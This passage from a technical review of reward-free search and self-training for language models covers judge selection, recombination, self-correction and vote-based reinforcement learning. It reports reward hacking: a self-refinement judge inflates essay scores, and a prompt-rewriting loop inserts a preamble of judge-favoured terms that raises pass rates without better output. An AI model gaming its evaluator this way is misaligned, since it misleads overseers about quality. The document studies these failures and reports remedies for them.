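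Asking the judge different questions helped somewhat more. It separately rated whether an attempt met the task's requirements, produced the expected output and avoided signs of failure in its logs. The judge ranked 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly using any one of these criteria, and 78.3% using all three together. Guan and Du found a similar advantage for judges that each looked at a different aspect.

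The best-known result comes from Terminal-Bench V2, where GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each of 89 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more tasks, whereas perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, or about eight more. The judge was older and weaker than the model it judged, so a useful judge doesn't have to be the better problem-solver. But the attempts included error messages and command output, which gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on either model's opinion.

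On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the same judge chose among one attempt from each of three models. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues, while the three models averaged 76.1% and the best of them solved 76.8%. Coverage was 84.4%, so the judge closed about a quarter of the gap between average accuracy and coverage. These gains are consistent with the limit that Buvanesh and colleagues describe, since the judge missed most of the possible improvement in both experiments.

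Kwok and colleagues also designed a tournament that compares neighbours in a random ring and then compares every candidate with a few leaders. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selecting from 20 attempts per task raised this to at most 65.9% with V1, 67.1% with the new tournament and 67.4% when the judge compared all pairs. Nearly all the gain came from comparing candidates, and the choice of which pairs to compare made a difference of less than two points.

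Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO directly with this tournament. On mathematics with GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 8 points higher. On programming, it matched the tournament's accuracy at two thirds of the cost. To keep the comparison even, they gave both methods a single criterion and used the generator as its own judge, whereas the original Terminal-Bench experiment used three separate criteria and an outside judge.

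## Repeated refinement and recombination: how errors spread within a search

When a search just picks from a finished pool of candidates, a misjudgement affects only the answer it returns. If the search also feeds candidates back to the model to produce new ones, the model may copy one candidate's mistake into several others.

A self-reinforcing error becomes more frequent or more confident because the process reuses its own output or judgement. Plain sampling can repeat a mistake many times without reinforcing it, because the mistake's share stays about the same however many samples the model writes. In a loop that reuses its own output, a mistake can spread from 6% of the candidates to 40%.

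Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests checking whether a search has amplified a judge's error by comparing the gap between the judge's average score and the average true quality before and after the search. A larger gap afterwards means the search has amplified the error, while an unchanged gap means the judge was wrong from the start and the search made it no worse. For example, a judge that gives every essay one point too many has a constant gap of 1, but this does no harm because it still ranks the essays correctly.

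### Two loops

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses one model and three prompts to improve a single answer. The first prompt asks for an answer, the second for feedback on it, and the third for a revision based on that feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat until the loop meets a stopping condition. In one example the model makes a dull chatbot reply more engaging, and in another it makes a program run faster.

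One reported gain was on CommonGen-Hard, a task of writing text that includes a given set of words, where refinement raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the same prompts and got a smaller gain, from 53.0 to 61.1. They noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller description in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refining that answer lowered the score to 75.1. Much of the original gain probably came from the clearer instructions in the feedback prompt.

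Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) works on a whole pool instead of one answer. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, define it as follows:

1. The model writes N candidates from the question alone.
2. The search draws N random groups of K candidates from the pool.
3. For each group, the model reads the question and the K candidates and writes one improved solution.
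4. The N new solutions replace the old pool, and the search returns to step 2.
5. After T rounds, the search returns a random candidate or the majority answer.

The method never scores candidates, so it relies on the model to detect errors as it writes and to reuse the sound parts of earlier solutions. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contribute a correct intermediate step. With only one parent (K = 1), the procedure becomes self-refinement. Increasing the number of parents from one to two brought the largest gain.

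Venkatraman and colleagues compared several methods using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. RSA ran for ten rounds with pools of 16 candidates and groups of four, then returned a candidate at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Single attempt | Self-refinement | Majority voting | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
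| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6 | 51.4 | – | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA (multiple-choice knowledge) | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Voting and RSA each used 160 generated solutions per problem, although RSA's prompts were longer because each contained four earlier solutions. Self-refinement used only ten, so its lower scores may partly reflect this smaller number. RSA's lead over voting on AIME-25 is about one and a half problems out of 30, averaged over four runs. RSA raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%.

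### Revising an answer without feedback

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to review its own reasoning usually made it less accurate. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. Some earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop reviewing. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with that help but fell to 74.7% without it.

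Whether a revision helps depends on two rates, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured for 29 open models. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate h is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share a of the first answers is right, revision changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ah.

In two of Zhang's cases, revision corrected the same share of wrong answers, 35%. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and revision spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers. But the model had many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to correct, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on grade-school mathematics, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points even though revision spoiled 19.1% of its right answers.

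If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach r/(r + h) wherever it started. That is about 87% in the first case and 65% in the second, so repeated revision would lower the high starting accuracy and raise the low one. Stopping at the correct answer made such a difference in the early papers because a loop that ends as soon as an answer is right has a harm rate of zero, so its accuracy cannot fall.

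Later evidence is more favourable to self-correction than the 2023 results. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Open models, including some not trained for long reasoning, often corrected the errors within the same response. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it made itself.

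In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. A model can check such an answer by substituting the values into the conditions, and revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of all cases.

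The results were weaker where answers are harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It therefore lost 38% of the answers it had first got right. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

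Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first attempt, so some of the gains may come from extra computation. A second independent attempt, or a longer first one, might have done as well. Extra computation may also explain some of Zhang's results, since at least one model had only 256 tokens for its answer and may have needed more.

Zhang's results are also less encouraging overall, with revision lowering accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. In another test with 11 models, stronger instructions to change the answer spoiled more answers than they corrected. The general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning no longer holds, but users can't assume that another round of revision will help, especially if the first answers are already good.

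One remedy is to decide whether to revise each answer. Zhang trained a classifier to make that choice from features of the first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But the classifier was trained using known correct answers, and it sometimes blocked useful revisions. On a causal-reasoning task, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%.

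A stronger model still needs feedback. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to develop instructions for spreadsheet tasks from its successful and failed attempts. The best instructions, based only on the failures, raised its accuracy from 50.2% to 85.8%. GPT-5.5 did not achieve that gain when it repeatedly revised each answer using only the task and its previous response.

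### Essay scores that rise without the quality

On open-ended tasks, the judge in a refinement loop can become more generous as the loop continues, so that its scores rise while people's ratings of the output stall or fall. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) call this in-context reward hacking in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. It is a form of overoptimisation that requires no change to the model's weights.

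The experiment started with 23 college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge, and each essay went through five rounds of feedback and editing. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model. Three people then scored each version out of 10, using the same written criteria as the judge, and no rater saw two versions from the same series.

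The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores then rose far above the human scores and stayed high even when the human scores fell in the last round. This gap grew during the search, which is amplification in Wahi's sense. The human raters agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in the later ones.

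Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge made the same misjudgements because they were the same model, but their own control limits that explanation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to those of the human raters. If the misjudgements came from the model alone, the fresh copy should have made them too, so something in the conversation must have raised the judge's scores. Perhaps the judge gave higher scores when it saw that its advice had been followed.

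Giving the author and the judge separate contexts reduced the problem. When both saw the same history, the gap between judge and human scores was clear, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though there were too few essays to show that it had disappeared. The results from the fresh copy are a better reason to score each version in a new conversation, but that copy's scores never guided the editing. If they had, the author might have found other weaknesses in the fresh judge.

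Stopping after the first round or two would have kept much of the improvement that people saw. But the judge's score couldn't have been used to decide when to stop, because it stayed high when the human scores fell. The gap between the judge's and human scores was smaller for GPT-4, whose human scores were rising in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens today.

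### How a rare fault fills a pool

Recombination can spread a fault even if the model usually leaves it out. Suppose each new candidate has K parents, and a small share p of the pool has the fault. A fraction of about Kp of the parent groups then cont
ain one faulty parent. If the model copies the fault from such a group with probability q, the faulty share of the next pool is about Kpq. This share grows if q is above 1/K, which is 25% with four parents. A rare correct step can spread in the same way, which is how recombination can improve a pool.

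Buvanesh and colleagues found that larger pools can lower accuracy. They ran RSA on 131 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-OSS-20B, using pools of 8, 32 and 128 candidates. Accuracy rose over the ten rounds, but it ended 6 points lower with 128 candidates than with 8, despite about 16 times as much computation.

They traced one cause on a single problem. The task was to write a complete Python program in one reply, but some replies tried to call a tool to test their logic. The scoring system doesn't support tool calls, so those replies failed. With 128 candidates, their share grew from 5.8% of the first pool to 40% of the last, even though every prompt asked for a program. With 8 candidates, such replies remained rare.

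Chance may explain part of that difference. If each initial candidate has a 5.8% chance of being faulty, a pool of 8 has no faulty candidates 62% of the time, whereas a pool of 128 almost always has several. A single faulty candidate in a small pool can also disappear if the model happens not to copy it.

This one problem can't account for the whole loss, because it contributes less than a point and the loss was six points, or about eight of the 131 problems. Other problems may have had similar faults, but Venkatraman and colleagues offer another explanation for why larger pools can do worse. If groups stay the same size, good solutions need more rounds to spread through a larger pool. In their own tests, which used pools of up to 32, accuracy on two of the tasks fell slightly at the largest sizes.

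Pruning the candidates after each round was effective. Buvanesh and colleagues had the same model score every candidate with SCORPIO, the group-scoring method, and used only the top half as parents. On the problem they had studied, tool calls almost disappeared and final accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the benchmark, larger pools now improved results instead of worsening them. This supports both explanations, since pruning removes faulty candidates and helps good ones spread faster.

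A judge can easily reject a reply that contains a tool call instead of a program. But a fault that the judge preferred would survive pruning and spread faster than under random selection.

### Pools that lose the correct answer

A pool can also become too uniform, a problem known as diversity collapse. RSA replaces every candidate in each round, so a correct solution survives only if the model reproduces it. Suppose one candidate in a pool of 16 is correct, and the model sees candidates in groups of four and writes a correct solution from half of the groups that contain that candidate. The next pool then has no correct candidate about 12% of the time.

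Venkatraman and colleagues found that coverage hardly changed on competition mathematics but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. The share of correct candidates rose, so a user who receives one answer still benefits. The loss of coverage matters in later rounds, because coverage limits how far that share can rise. Maheswaran and colleagues found that when one model did all the recombining, both diversity and coverage fell across rounds on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

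When none of the four parent solutions was correct, Qwen3 models never wrote a correct solution on AIME 2025, and GPT-OSS models did so 3% to 9% of the time on HMMT 2025. When all four were correct, the new solution was almost always correct. So recombination mostly preserves and spreads existing correct answers.

These recovery rates make recombination look somewhat worse than it is. Groups with no correct parent come mainly from the hardest problems, where a fresh attempt would usually fail too. A pool also gets more than one chance to recover. If each of 16 groups with no correct parent independently had a 3% to 9% chance of producing a correct solution, at least one would succeed 39% to 78% of the time. The real chance is probably much lower, because the groups all address the same problem and may share the same mistake.

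The first pool has a large effect on the result. On AIME 2025, a search that used Qwen3-4B-Thinking for the first pool and the weaker Qwen3-4B-Instruct for recombination reached 88%. With the roles reversed, it reached 65%.

Maheswaran and colleagues tried to preserve diversity by mixing two models. The stronger model writes the first pool, and the search then divides the recombination between the two according to confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, this kept diversity and coverage higher than using a single model. The effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. On that benchmark, one pair of models scored 1.9 points above its stronger member alone, while another pair scored 1.4 points below its own. A search that mixes models, like one that uses outside judges, is only loosely reward-free, though it also reduces cost.

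Stopping early can help by leaving answers unchanged once they agree. Maheswaran and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with pools of four and groups of two. Standard RSA scored 93.3%. Recombining only the groups whose answers differed, and voting in the rest, raised the score to 97.5%, or five more puzzles. With a single round of recombination, this rule scored 94.2%.

Agreement was a safer stopping signal here than it would be on harder tasks, because most answers were right from the start. Maheswaran and colleagues leave to future work a rule for stopping the whole search when it converges.

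### Prompt revision and the judge's preferred words

The same kind of loop can revise a prompt that a model will use on many questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on such loops in commercial contract and compliance work. In one case, a model rewrote the instructions of an agent that finds and explains faults in contract clauses. A judge model passed or failed each explanation by comparing it with a human reviewer's.

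The rewritten instructions required the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at identifying faulty clauses did not change. Nobody had told the rewriting model which terms would raise the score, and it found them by keeping the changes that scored well.

The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the two rates probably cover different groups of cases. Wahi's test sets had between 9 and 100 cases. In that range, only a set of 65 could produce both percentages, and none of the sets had 65.

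This judge had a human explanation to compare with, so the loop was not fully reward-free. A judge with no reference would probably be at least as lenient. Wahi points out in the other paper that a misleading explanation in one refinement loop may affect one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later answer of that kind. But people can read a prompt, compare its versions and restore an older one.

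Several of Wahi's remedies limit what a revision can do. The system caps the number of edits, checks that the new prompt still works, and restores the old one if the pass rate drops. Over roughly fifty rounds, such checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. None of them is enough to stop a small, valid edit that raises the pass rate by appealing to the judge without improving the output.

Wahi also keeps some test cases hidden from the rewriting model. On a contract-editing task with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. The similar gains make it unlikely that the prompt was just fitted to the visible cases. But a model judge scored both groups, and wording that the judge favoured would have raised both rates. Detecting this requires a separate measure of quality, such as the precision figure that revealed the useless preamble.

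Liu and colleagues used known answers to test each revision of an agent's instructions. They kept a revision only if accuracy on a validation set did not fall, and stopped a run after five rounds in a row in which the revision lowered accuracy or changed nothing. Across three models, only 55 of 388 revisions set a new best score, so a loop that accepted every revision would mostly have accumulated changes with no measurable benefit. Even with this check, two of the 11 final sets of revised instructions lowered accuracy on new test questions, one by 6.6 points.

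## Training on the model's own votes and confidence

Label-free training updates a model's weights using the signals from a search as rewards. After training, one attempt may be as accurate as a whole search was before. But the trained model also produces the next round of votes, so a mistaken vote makes the same mistake more likely next time. People can read and delete a faulty instruction, but they can't easily find or reverse a faulty change to the weights.

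### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. For each question, training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Half of the answers go forward to training, where each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
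4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable.
5. The updated model answers the question again, and its new votes set a new label.

The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), turns each answer's reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the average reward for all the answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If five of eight answers match the label, those five get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. If all eight match, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. So if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, training on that question can't correct it.

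### Why the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what repeated updates do. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If each round of training ran until it reached the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the current model, the new probability would be

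p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the earlier sharpening formula with the vote as the score, and β again sets the penalty for moving away from the model. If the majority answer has probability p, each round multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 0.40 rises to about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong majority answer rises at the same rate.

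Real training takes one small step per round and covers only part of that distance. Even so, when He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote, the probability of the majority answer rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

Their theorem states that p approaches 1, so the model ends up always giving the answer that won its first vote. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises that answer's probability. A stable majority is a strong assumption, because their standard set-up takes only eight samples per vote, so an answer that isn't the most probable can easily win. In the earlier example, the right answer had a probability of 30% and one wrong answer had 40%. If the right answer wins the first vote by luck, a full update with β = 1 raises it to 54% and lowers the wrong one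 to 26%, and later votes will tend to favour the right answer. A wrong answer that started behind can become entrenched in the same way. Training on other questions can also change the majority, since all questions share the same weights.

The theorem's assumption that every update raises p is too weak. A probability that goes from 0.5 to 0.55, then 0.575, and keeps adding half the previous gain will rise forever without passing 0.6. Results on the four test problems suggest that real updates don't stall this way, but the theorem needs a minimum step size to rule it out.

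The takeover also depends on measuring the penalty from the latest model in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, p in the example would stop at 0.64. He and colleagues added a similar penalty during training, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak, because they set β to 0.005, which would let the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

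### Gains beyond the original vote

If training on one question did not affect the model's answers to others, the trained model could at best match the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found much larger gains. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On the AMC competition problems, single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. (The vote figure comes from He and colleagues, who label the comparison AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the AMC score in Zuo and colleagues' paper.) On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, training on votes worked nearly as well as training on the same questions with their true answers.

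Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were mostly different from one another, so even when the label was wrong, they usually didn't match it and correctly got a reward of 0.

However, reward accuracy can be high even when the update reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose the label is a wrong answer that appears in 17% of the samples, while the right answer appears in 5%. Then 78% of the rewards are correct. But GRPO gives each sample with the wrong label an advantage of about +2.2 and every other sample, including those with the right answer, about −0.45, which trains the model towards the wrong answer.

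Another possible explanation is that the model learned largely to reach an answer and stop, which helps on every question, whether or not its label was right. The results by difficulty suggest this. Before training, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9% right) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%), so a lack of mathematical ability was probably not its main obstacle. After training on the easiest problems, its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and their average length fell from 2,339 to 624. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

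*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found less favourable results. Most of the gains came from problems the model could already solve some of the time. More problems went from right to wrong than the model learned to solve, and the damage was irreversible once the vote had settled on a wrong answer.

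### Rise and collapse

Longer training on more problems eventually reverses the gains, which is another case of overoptimisation. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using votes as rewards. On three competition benchmarks, the model at first matched or beat one trained with the true answers. Its accuracy then fell, while the share of its answers that agreed with the majority kept rising.

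They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per vote. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

More votes didn't prevent collapse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found instead that larger groups delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. Their larger model and different training set may explain the disagreement.

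Training on confidence rewards amplifies the biases that confidence scores have when they are used to select responses. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model's answers became very short. When the reward was low average entropy or high average log-probability, the responses filled with repetition. Selection can only pick such responses if the model happens to write them, but training makes the model write them more often.

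Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Voting depends only on the final answer, so making a response shorter or more repetitive doesn't increase its reward.

### Small sets of problems

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects errors or only reinforces existing preferences by training a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

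Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers already knew that sharpening would help on them. Two such cases are also weak evidence about problems in general.

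The number of training problems had a clearer effect. With 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. When the researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training on 32 stayed stable and training on 512 collapsed every time. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. By their measure, the model's output distribution moved by 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as far with 512.

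Small sets may also be safer because training on them largely stops by itself. The model's answers to each of the 32 problems soon agreed almost completely, and GRPO makes no update when all the answers to a problem agree. Training continues on a large set because the model keeps reaching questions on which its answers still differ.

In a harsher test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Only one or two votes were right at a few early steps, and none were right after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and on AMC problems still rose. Correct labels can't explain this gain, so better benchmark results are not evidence that the votes were right. The model may again have learned to finish its answers.

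He and colleagues conclude that training on a small test set is a safe use of these rewards. However, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that training on votes collapsed for both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. They gave every method a fixed number of updates and measured accuracy at the end. The two models' original accuracies were 0.8% and 0.3%, so they had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

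On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, training on votes lowered the accuracy of the same small Qwen model from 39.5% to 10.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. The model's initial accuracy on the questions seems to matter at least as much as the number of questions.

### Methods that aim to prevent collapse

Bai and colleagues try to steady the labels with a second, slower model. After each update, its weights become

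θ_slow ← m·θ_slow + (1 − m)·θ_current,

with m at a value such as 0.99. Both models answer each question and vote together, and a filter removes responses with unusually low entropy. In their test, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 61.5% on MATH-500. An earlier method that also trains on majority votes took it to 79.2% at best, but it had fallen to 47.5% by the end. With the slow model, it finished at 79.7%, and adding the filter made almost no difference to that score.

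The slow model supplies only a quarter of the votes, so it can't correct an error that the current model makes consistently. With m = 0.99, the influence of the original weights on the slow model also halves about every 69 updates, so the slow model gradually picks up the same errors. The method prevented collapse for the length of these runs, but its design doesn't guarantee that it would do so indefinitely.

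*TTPO* (test-time policy optimisation; Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats answers that agree with the majority vote differently from those that disagree. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-1.7B's majority vote was wrong on about 85% of the problems, but when the vote was wrong, about 79% of the answers that disagreed with it were wrong too. TTPO therefore penalises disagreeing answers, focusing on improbable tokens written where the model seemed confident. For agreeing answers, it gives a copy of the model the majority answer as a hint and trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities.

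The 79% figure is weaker support than it seems. When the vote is wrong, every correct answer disagrees with it, so TTPO penalises all the correct answers along with the other wrong answers. Most of the penalised answers are wrong, but the penalty doesn't favour the right answer. The benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the hints. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that the hints train the model's quick mode to reason more like its slower "thinking" mode, even if the majority answer is wrong.

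TTPO still raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy across three recent mathematics competitions from 38.0% to 45.2%, while TTRL reached 40.2%. When the training problems came from a separate dataset, TTPO averaged 40.1% on five competitions, compared with 39.7% for a similar method that used the true answers. All the models were from the Qwen3 family.

These figures come from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) in each run, which the researchers could identify only by scoring the checkpoints against known answers. A user without those answers could not pick the best checkpoint, and the agreement score would not help because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. TTPO's runs lasted only 100 steps, so they show how high accuracy can rise but don't test whether the method avoids a later collapse.

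The fixed-budget comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. Their own method, PC-Dr.DPO, is designed to make smaller updates when fewer answers agree. This reduces the harm from votes that a different sample might have reversed, but a wrong answer with a large majority still gets a full-sized update. They accept that label-free training generally can't identify such errors.

They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, 18 were outright wins, four were ties and two were cases where every method collapsed. Across all 30, PC-Dr.DPO collapsed twice, TTRL three times and an entropy-based method 11 times. Training on votes was therefore much less prone to collapse than training on confidence, and the refinement added a little more stability.

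Changing the reward has had modest effects. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer when agreement is strong and rarer answers when it is weak. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained this way averaged 38.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for TTRL and 38.3% for training with true answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it passes a strict test of agreement, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. The strict test excludes narrow majorities but not a wrong answer that nearly every sample shares.

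### Differences between models

The same reward can improve one model and make another collapse. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size and family that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with further training on worked examples improved for a while before collapsing.

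*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) found a similar pattern with rewards for confidence and brevity. Qwen3 models gained a lot and a distilled Llama model gained modestly, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start with every reward. Yet when Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on votes over small test sets, its average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. So the outcome depends on the reward and the training set as well as the model family.

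The most effective reward Zhang, Cheng and Chu tested was a penalty for length, which contains no information about confidence or correctness. It raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 41.0% to 63.1%, compared with 62.6% for training with true answers. Memorised benchmark answers can't explain all of this gain, because accuracy on AIME 2026, which came out after the model, rose from 9.2% to 36.7%. If many of the original responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, shorter responses would be enough to raise accuracy. Every run eventually collapsed, so the researchers stopped each one at its peak on a validation set, which means these figures also depended on known answers.

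He and colleagues propose using collapse to test which models are worth training. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the rewards based on the true answers. A model reaches this step only when it gives nearly the same wrong answer every time on almost every question. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from later training with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

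As defined, the test compares each reward with the true one, so it requires known answers, although they say it does not. Someone without labels would need a substitute, such as a sudden rise in agreement, and would have to show that it predicts gains equally well. The correlation also comes from only seven models.

### Self-verification on Countdown

A model's own verdict on an answer may be a better reward than its confidence if the answer is easy to check. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. With the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and the target 20, one solution is (7 + 3) × 2. They had the model write an expression, then prompted it again to check the expression's numbers, form and value and return true or false.

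The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. In one sentence, the researchers say they computed reward scores with the true scoring function, which would make this ordinary training with an external check. But they also describe the model's verdict as the proxy reward used in training, and they measure how often it agreed with the true reward. Agreement fell around step 200, then recovered to more than one half. If the reward had come from the true function, agreement would have been perfect throughout. The researchers most likely used the model's verdict as the reward, and used the true function only to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model.

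He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because checking an expression is a fixed calculation. In their experiment, though, the model did the calculation and could get it wrong, so the signal still came from the model itself. The training used no labels, but it did use detailed checking instructions that people had written.

Training used 4,000 puzzles, whereas 512 problems were enough to cause collapse with votes. True accuracy still kept rising after the model's verdicts had become less reliable. The instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version improved with only one, which suggests that a model's verdicts are useful only if it can follow the checking instructions.

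The label-free baseline was weak because it was trained on average log-probability, one of the rewards that had led to repetition. Comparing with majority voting on the same puzzles would show more clearly how much the checking adds. Countdown is also an unusually favourable test, since a few lines of arithmetic can check whether an expression is right.

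## What reward models and external checks add, and what they cost

Most tasks are harder to check than Countdown. Outside guidance usually means paying for human judgements, writing tests or running a compute-heavy simulation, so the case for reward-free search depends on what that guidance would add and how much money, work or compute it would take.

### Three sources of guidance

| | External check | Reward model | Self-generated signal |
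|---|---|---|---|
| Information it adds | Facts about this output | Human judgements of other outputs | None beyond what the model has learned |
| Typical error | Passes outputs that fail in ways it doesn't test | Overrates outputs unlike its training data | Approves the generator's own mistakes |
| Cost to build | Low for an existing proof checker, high for a thorough test suite | Many human comparisons and a training run | Almost nothing |
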